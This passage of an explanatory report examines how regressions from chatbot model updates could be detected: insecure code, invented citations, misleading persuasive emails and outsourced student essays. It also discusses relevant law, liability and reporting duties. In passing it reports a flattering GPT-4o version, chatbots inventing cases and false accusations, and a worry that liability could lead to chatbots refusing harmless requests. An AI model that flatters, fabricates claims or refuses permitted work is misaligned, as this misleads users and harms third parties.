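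Independent events that average 60 a month vary by about √60, or 7.7, from one month to the next, so a month with 63 is nothing unusual. To tell the two rates apart, the researchers need to count for this many months:

months = [(1.645 × √λ₀ + 0.84 × √λ₁) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₀)]²

Here λ₀ is the old monthly count and λ₁ is the new one. The formula uses the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power as the one for release tests, but with 1.645 in place of 1.96 because only a false rise counts as a false alarm. If all the code comes from the updated model, the bracket is (12.74 + 7.13) ÷ 12 = 1.66, and squaring it gives 2.7 months. If only a quarter of the code does, the bracket is (12.74 + 6.67) ÷ 3 = 6.47, which gives 42 months.

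Cutting the share to a quarter also cuts the extra flaws to a quarter, and the wait grows roughly with the square of that. The right-hand column below adds a delay between writing the code and finding the flaw:

| Share of code from the updated model | Extra flaws a month, eventually | Months of counting, no delay | Months of counting, average delay of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 3 | 15 |
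| Half | 6 | 11 | 28 |
| A quarter | 3 | 42 | 63 |
| A tenth | 1.2 | 259 | 283 |

The last column assumes that a hidden flaw is equally likely to come to light in any month. Three months after the update, only about 22% of the flaws coming to light would be in code written since the update, so most would still come from the old version.

Even these waits are too short, because they assume researchers know the old rate exactly. If they have to estimate it from an equally long period before the update, the 3-month wait becomes about 6 months, with another 6 months of data from before the update, and the 42-month wait becomes about 84, with another 84 from before. Flaws also cluster, since one badly written project can contribute several. If clustering doubles the variance, it doubles the wait. The most serious problem is that the formula assumes constant use, and a 20% rise is much smaller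 than the growth in Claude Code's share of commits.

Counting every reported flaw, regardless of who wrote the code, would avoid the problem of missing signatures but worsen dilution. If agents write 5.9% of the code, as they did in those commits, and people's code is equally likely to have flaws, an update that affected every agent at once would raise the total by only about 1.2%.

A release test avoids both dilution and delay. Every answer comes from a known version, and the tester checks for flaws straight away, so the developer could have the result before launch. If the update raises the share of flawed programs from 10% to 12%, also a 20% increase, the usual sample-size formula gives about 3,830 answers per version.

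### Scanning signed code without waiting for victims

Researchers can look for flaws before anybody reports them. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Yue Liu (2026) scanned code before and after each of 302,600 commits signed by AI assistants to find the problems each commit introduced. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem. Of the problems Liu tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code, which gives a rough idea of the share not caught.

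Liu's method for comparing assistants could also compare model versions wherever the commit trailer names the model. If problems appeared in 10% of the old version's commits and 12% of the new one's, researchers would need about 3,830 commits from each, as in the release test, or several times more to allow for similar commits within a project. Khosravani and Mockus report more than 320,000 commits a month from agents that sign them, so a popular model could supply enough within weeks. This is probably the best way for an outsider to detect a regression in code that people publish.

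The comparison still has weaknesses. The first people to switch to a new version may give it harder tasks, so it would be best to compare commits of similar size from the same projects. Many of the problems Liu's scanners report are untidy code that harms no customer. Users who remove the trailers from their commits may also check their code more or less carefully than other users do.

Another option is to group reported flaws by when the code was written, but then the newest code looks safest because people have had the least time to find its flaws. Researchers have to compare code of the same age, for instance by counting only flaws found within six months of the code being written. With that cutoff, they have to wait at least six months for the first result.

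### Versions that disappear before anyone can count

OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after finishing its release. Suppose that version had also written 20% more flawed code, and that all 60 monthly flaws in the example came from it. In three days, it would have added about one flaw to the usual six, even if people had found every flaw immediately.

Ordinary updates stay in use longer, but often not long enough to be assessed. A developer that replaces its model every two months would release 21 versions in the 42 months needed to assess one of them. The count could still show a gradual decline over many versions, though no single version would stand out.

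If the developer doesn't announce an update, outsiders also lack a date to test. They can find one by giving the chatbot the same few hundred prompts every day and recording when its answers change, although a gradual release will blur the date. This sets the date before anyone looks at the counts. Searching the counts for a jump and assuming that an update caused it is less reliable, because two years of monthly counts have 23 places where a jump could appear, and random variation will often produce a convincing one.

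Things other than the model can also change without notice, as the VS Code episode showed. Anyone keeping a field count should therefore log changes in default settings, signatures and scanners alongside the dates of model updates.

### What an outsider can still conclude

An outsider can often put a limit on the harm. The number of flaws found in signed code is a minimum for the number that involved AI, provided that the signatures are right. The identity also gives limits. If harm has tripled and use has at most doubled, the product of the other two factors must have risen by at least half, so the model got worse, people began catching less of its bad output, or both. In the login-page example, people were catching less, which the developer would still want to know.

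A flat count is also informative. Suppose a quarter of the code comes from the updated model, and the total stays at exactly 60 flaws a month for a year. If nothing else has changed and flaws are found quickly, this rules out a rise of more than about 25% in the new version's flaw rate, with 95% confidence. That excludes a doubling but not the 20% rise in the example.

A rising trend in harm deserves attention even if nobody can explain it. For example, readers of scientific papers need better checks on citations whether the rise comes from one model, several models or more people using them. But the trend alone is a poor reason to withdraw a particular model version, because the previous version may have been worse.

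If the rise begins soon after an update, the outsider should promptly run a release test, while the developer still offers the old version. The tasks should be based on the kinds of flaws in the count. If there is a cluster of login pages that don't check passwords, for instance, the outsider could ask both versions for a few thousand login pages.

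## Who could detect these harms, and what would make them look

An outsider can only run a release test after suspecting that something is wrong. Nobody sees the whole path from a model update to a stolen card number, but many organisations see part of it:

| Possible detector | Can see | Lacks | Gains by looking | Loses by looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's developer | Versions, release dates, many of the conversations | What happened to the output afterwards | Cheap fixes before launch | Time, and it creates evidence for lawsuits |
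| Firm that builds on the model | Its product's output and its customers' complaints | Other firms' results | Fewer angry customers | Testing costs |
| Code hosts and package registries | Published code, signatures, requests for missing packages | Private code and unsigned AI use | A safer service | Staff time, friction with projects |
| Publishers | Manuscripts and reference lists | The chatbot and version | Fewer corrections | Speed, and some embarrassment |
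| Courts | Filings, and explanations they can demand | Errors nobody challenges | Less time wasted on false cases | Clerks' time |
| Schools | Homework and supervised exams | The student's conversations | Grades that mean something | Marking time, disputes with students |
| Platforms | Posts, accounts and how far a message spreads | Private emails and what readers believe | Fewer deceptive campaigns | Traffic, accusations of censorship |
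| Independent researchers | Published work, and any version still on offer | Developers' logs | Publications | Money, and possibly their accounts |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | Technical staff and an agreed measure | Earlier warning | Budget, conflict with companies |

Only the developer can compare two versions before the public uses the new one, and it can act quickly when an automatic measure gets worse. In June 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The update was supposed to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, which presumably mark answers that may break OpenAI's content rules. A login page open to SQL injection breaks no such rule, so a rise in insecure pages would probably have gone unnoticed.

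Developers also change settings to please users. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 because users preferred faster responses. It accidentally shortened the "Extended" thinking time too, and restored that setting 25 days later. OpenAI's notes include no figures on whether code or citations got worse in the meantime. The model's name stayed the same, so an outsider who noticed more flaws that January would have had no new model to link them to.

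A firm that builds on the model can be even better placed than the developer to detect these harms if it also hosts what the model produces. For example, a company that sells a website builder can record which version of the model wrote each page, scan the code and find out when somebody breaks in. Change.org was in a similar position with its petitions. But such a firm can't tell whether its competitors have the same problem, and it may not know what the developer changed.

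Even a model's name doesn't always identify the version. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, people who used GPT-5.6 Sol in its coding tool Codex stayed on the July version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). An outsider who tested the model in ChatGPT that month might have learned little about the code Codex was writing, though anyone who knew about the difference could have compared the two versions.

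Money is another obstacle, because whoever pays for a test gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a regression costs 500 small firms $1,000 each, and a test that would reveal it costs $20,000. The test is worth $500,000 to the firms together, but no single firm would pay $20,000 to save $1,000.

### What developers say they owe third parties

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published description of how it wants its chatbot to behave, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. Claude is supposed to weigh factors such as how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. It should also hold itself to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what a user requests.

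By that standard, the insecure login page clearly fails, since the shop owner never asked for a flaw. An invented citation also fails, because Anthropic wants Claude to assert only what it believes and to admit uncertainty.

The case of the campaigner's email is less clear. Anthropic does not count a persuasive essay as a lie by Claude, even if it contradicts Claude's views, because Claude and the user both know that Claude isn't speaking for itself. The residents who receive the email don't know that. So whether Claude should write that traffic will double depends on Anthropic's guidance about harm, which requires judging each case.

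In the case of the student's essay, the most relevant guidance from Askell and colleagues is about the student. They say it is fine for people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, but that the situation is different when someone has said they want to improve their own abilities. Classmates and employers are covered only by the general guidance against harming third parties.

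In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals. It also warns about mistakes that hurt people outside the conversation, such as false and damaging information about a person that spreads on social media. It says it will not allow anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but none of the changes it described concerned third parties.

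The two companies differ in how much they leave to the model's judgment. OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions unless a higher-ranking rule forbids doing so. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that the models shouldn't pursue it on their own because OpenAI would then be settling moral questions for everybody. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking for an ethical justification.

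Anthropic's approach gives the model more room to protect a stranger, while OpenAI's makes the model more predictable. Neither works if the model doesn't notice the harm. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, the agent had recognised the risk in only about a fifth of the runs where old security flaws came back. Better principles might help when the agent recognises the risk. When it doesn't, the developer needs better training, and tests that show whether the training worked.

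OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that uses a small number of examples to check its models against as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. The tests are good for finding a rule that a model has misunderstood, but poorly suited to detecting a rise in flawed programs from 10% to 12%, which takes thousands of answers from each version of the model.

Developers could report such a rise in a system card, the document that describes a new model's tests. Google DeepMind published results on manipulation for Gemini 3 Pro, but Reuel and colleagues found little detail on social impacts in developers' reports. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) compares OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and finds their technical reports said little about how the companies protected even individual users.

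To cover all four harms, a system card would need to report at least how often working programs contain a security flaw, citations are invented or don't support the claim, persuasive texts contain a false claim, and student requests end in work ready to hand in. It would also need the same figures for the model's previous version on the same tasks.

### Complaints from people who never used the chatbot

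A third party's most direct option is to complain to the developer. OpenAI collects public feedback through forms and other channels, and has changed the Model Spec in response. But the person complaining has to know that a chatbot was involved and which company made it. They may also struggle to find anyone responsible. In December 2025, none of the four developers compared in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* listed a contact for responsible AI on its website or named who was accountable for it.

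A complaint form can catch visible harms, such as a false accusation against a named person or an invented article that a reader traces to a particular chatbot. If the complaint includes the text, the developer may be able to find it in its logs and identify which version of the chatbot wrote it. With a hundred complaints, the developer might detect a regression by comparing the number of complaints about each version relative to its usage. A single complaint isn't enough, since the old version made mistakes too.

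Researchers need a different reporting channel. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that AI developers handle reports of flaws as software companies handle reports of security flaws. It recommends a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer whose models may have the same flaw. This would suit an outsider who has compared two versions of a model on a few thousand login pages. It wouldn't help much with harms that no researcher has thought to test for, and the shop's customers would be unlikely to use it.

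Incident databases collect cases from many companies. According to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the OECD uses language models to find AI incidents in international news and has catalogued more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,600 reports, which people submit from news, industry and academic sources.

These databases are useful for finding out what kinds of things go wrong. They could include a newspaper story about invented references in a government report, or a big data leak if someone discovers that AI wrote the code. But newspapers can't report that the share of flawed programs rose from 44% to 48% unless somebody has already measured it. The number of entries also depends on how interested journalists are in AI.

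Social media can provide faster warnings. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and selected 575,000 as describing harm or distress from AI. Posts about grief over lost AI companions jumped within days of OpenAI launching GPT-5 and initially withdrawing GPT-4o in August 2025, and again within days of it retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

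However, the people grieving were users, and they knew exactly what had changed. More than 70% of the selected posts described harm to the writer. Some of those writers were third parties, including people whose photos somebody had turned into fake sexual images and employees who had to sort through colleagues' AI-generated work.

Rowe and colleagues labelled both the person harmed and the person using the AI, so one could in principle count such cases separately. But the label for the user was correct in only 67% of the cases they checked, and the errors were often due to vague posts. The selection was also imperfect, since about 15 in a sample of 50 selected posts did not describe an AI harm.

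A larger problem for this purpose is that the search left out posts that didn't mention an AI tool. A customer who posts that somebody stole their card number after they bought a lamp online has no reason to mention one. The method could probably pick up a surge in complaints about invented citations, because readers increasingly suspect a chatbot when a cited article doesn't exist. To find insecure code, it might work better to collect posts about break-ins at small websites, whether or not they mention AI, and then check the sites' public code for coding agents' signatures.

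### Which harms the law makes developers report

Most laws on AI incidents have disasters in mind:

| Law | What it covers | Do many small harms to third parties count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Rarely, since each incident has to be serious |
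| EU Digital Services Act | Systemic risks from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yes in principle, if the chatbot counts as such a service |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, including harm from risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents involving similarly large risks | No |

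California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, excludes small harms even if their total is huge. If an update added 40,000 flawed programs and each did $50,000 of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but the law's threshold applies to a single incident. The law also covers only certain kinds of danger, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. The state must give the public a way to report incidents, but the same definition applies to those reports.

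New York's law takes effect in January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, whereas California usually gives them 15 days, but the shorter deadline makes no difference to harms that nobody has to report.

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. One leak of medical records from an insecure website could plausibly count as a serious incident if a model wrote the flawed code. A false citation usually wouldn't, although one that led a doctor to give a dangerous treatment might. An inflated grade almost certainly wouldn't. The Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems applies to uses such as automated exam marking, not to a student who gets an essay from a general chatbot.

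The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, goes further by asking them to look for serious incidents in news reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell third parties how to report such incidents. Signatories must also assess the risk of harmful manipulation. An email to one village is too small to qualify, but an update that made millions of persuasive messages more misleading is arguably large enough.

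The Digital Services Act fits small harms best because it deals with systemic risks, which can build up from many minor events. It also lets approved researchers request data from the largest services. In 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, far above the Act's threshold for the largest services. But the Act was written for services that carry or find other people's content, so it could apply much more easily to invented sources in search answers than to a login page or an essay the chatbot writes itself.

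Data protection law offers a simpler way to detect these harms. In the EU, a shop whose customer records leak normally has 72 hours to notify the authorities, but it doesn't have to name the tool that wrote its code. Regulators could ask for this on the notification form. Many shop owners wouldn't know which version of the tool they used, but even its name and the date they used it would help connect leaks with updates to the tool.

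### Who should have to check

One side of the debate holds whoever publishes the code, paper or message responsible, because that person chose to use a chatbot and has the last chance to catch a mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, the judge fined lawyers who had cited cases that ChatGPT had invented.

The publisher also knows more about how people will use the output. OpenAI points out that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, what will happen to its answer or what safeguards exist outside it. A login page, for example, might be for a classroom exercise or a hospital. Anthropic expects companies that build on Claude to take responsibility for ensuring it is used appropriately on their platforms. It also considers direct harm generally worse than helping somebody who then does harm, as a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking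 class.

This argument is strongest for lawyers, doctors and researchers, who have the training to check what they publish. It is much weaker for the shop owner, who asked a chatbot for a login page because they couldn't write one and can't be expected to check it for SQL injection.

The other side argues that only the developer can see a change across millions of outputs. A lawyer who finds one false case among ten citations cannot tell whether last month's version of the chatbot would have invented none or two. Askell and colleagues make a similar point when explaining why Claude should follow Anthropic's guidelines. They write that Anthropic can see "patterns across many interactions" and consequences that individual conversations may not reveal. OpenAI also says that some unusual cases appear only at scale.

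In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that a user's carelessness is no excuse when the victim is someone else. If a chatbot falsely accuses a professor of sexual harassment, it doesn't help the professor that a careful user would have checked the claim.

Checking at the source also takes less work. If a million people each spend ten minutes inspecting a login page, they use about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 80 people. A developer can compare two versions of the chatbot on a few thousand pages overnight. But this doesn't replace the individual checks, because a test that finds no regression doesn't remove the flaws the old version already had. If people took a passed test as proof that the pages were safe, they might check less, and more flaws would reach customers.

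The publisher should check each output as well as they reasonably can, and the developer should also measure whether the rate of bad outputs has changed. Even careful publishers can't detect that change themselves, because each sees too few outputs. When users can't check outputs at all, the firm that sells them the tool should check for them. For example, a company that sells a website builder can scan every page before it goes online.

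Developers should also share dated version histories with code hosts and publishers, who can see some of what happens to the output.

### Making it worthwhile to look

If companies had to pay for these harms, they would have a reason to detect them early. Courts have already held firms responsible for their own chatbots. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* mentions that Air Canada had to compensate a customer after its website's chatbot gave wrong information. But that customer had used the chatbot and could show what it had said. The customers of an insecure shop usually don't have the conversation or know which model was used.

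Even third parties who know a chatbot was involved can lose in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should make some claims easier. It treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, but it applies only to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not a reader's wasted afternoon or an honest student's lost job offer. Many of these losses are also too small for one person to sue over, though group lawsuits can help.

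Liability can discourage testing. If a developer finds that a new version writes more insecure code and releases it anyway, the test result becomes evidence that it knew, while a developer that never ran the test can say it didn't know. The law could remove this advantage by treating the failure to run a standard test as negligence. It could also give some protection to developers that test and publish the results, although a developer might then run the easiest test that qualifies. Heavy liability might also lead developers to make chatbots that refuse harmless requests, which would hurt users and anyone their work would have helped.

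A tax is another way to make companies pay for external costs. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxes could discourage harmful activity, redistribute costs and gains, and pay for oversight. Their main examples include data centres that raise their neighbours' electricity and water bills. A tax is relatively practical there because utilities already measure consumption.

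A tax on every chatbot answer would be easy to collect, but the developer would pay the same for a secure login page as for an insecure one, so the tax would give it no reason to improve. A tax on flaws would give it a reason, but someone would first have to count the flaws and trace them to the right model, and there is no ready way to do this. If there were, much of the detection problem would already be solved. Faivre and Cen also warn that a tax may slow innovation and that companies may move to avoid it or pass it on to others. They add that harms such as privacy loss, which includes leaked customer records, may be poor candidates for taxation.

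The third use of a tax, paying for oversight, looks more promising here. A small levy could fund free citation checkers, audits of published websites and technical staff for regulators, who often can't match private salaries. It wouldn't have to be proportional to the harm. In the United States, it would also be easier to pass than ordinary legislation, since Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority and avoid a filibuster.

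A cheaper and more direct measure is to make developers publish what they can already see. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed this when the EU AI Act was still a draft, noting that social media companies already publish such reports. For each kind of harmful output, the developer would explain how it defines and detects the harm, how often it occurred, and how well its countermeasures worked. The developer could check a random sample instead of reading every conversation. If 10% of programs have a flaw, a sample of 1,000 would estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. Software can pick out the legal or medical answers for an expert to check.

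Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to object that hiring experts and covering many languages is expensive, that the results could damage their reputation, and that publishing them could help competitors. Cost is a fair objection for a small company, but much less so for one with hundreds of millions of users. Publishing error rates reveals little about how to build a rival product. The risk to reputation is real, because a company that measures honestly may appear worse than one that barely checks. This would be less of a problem if companies used a common method and an outside auditor checked their work.

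The reports would have to give results for each version. Suppose a company has two models in use and each writes half the code. If one goes from 10% flawed programs to 14% and the other from 10% to 6%, the company's overall rate stays at 10%, and readers of the report would see nothing wrong.

They would also have to cover business customers, whose contracts may limit what the developer can read. The developer could give those customers a scanner to run on their own systems, and ask them to send back only the model version, the number of programs checked and the number with flaws. For models that people download and run themselves, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the duty on companies that host such models for others, since nobody can collect reports from millions of private computers.
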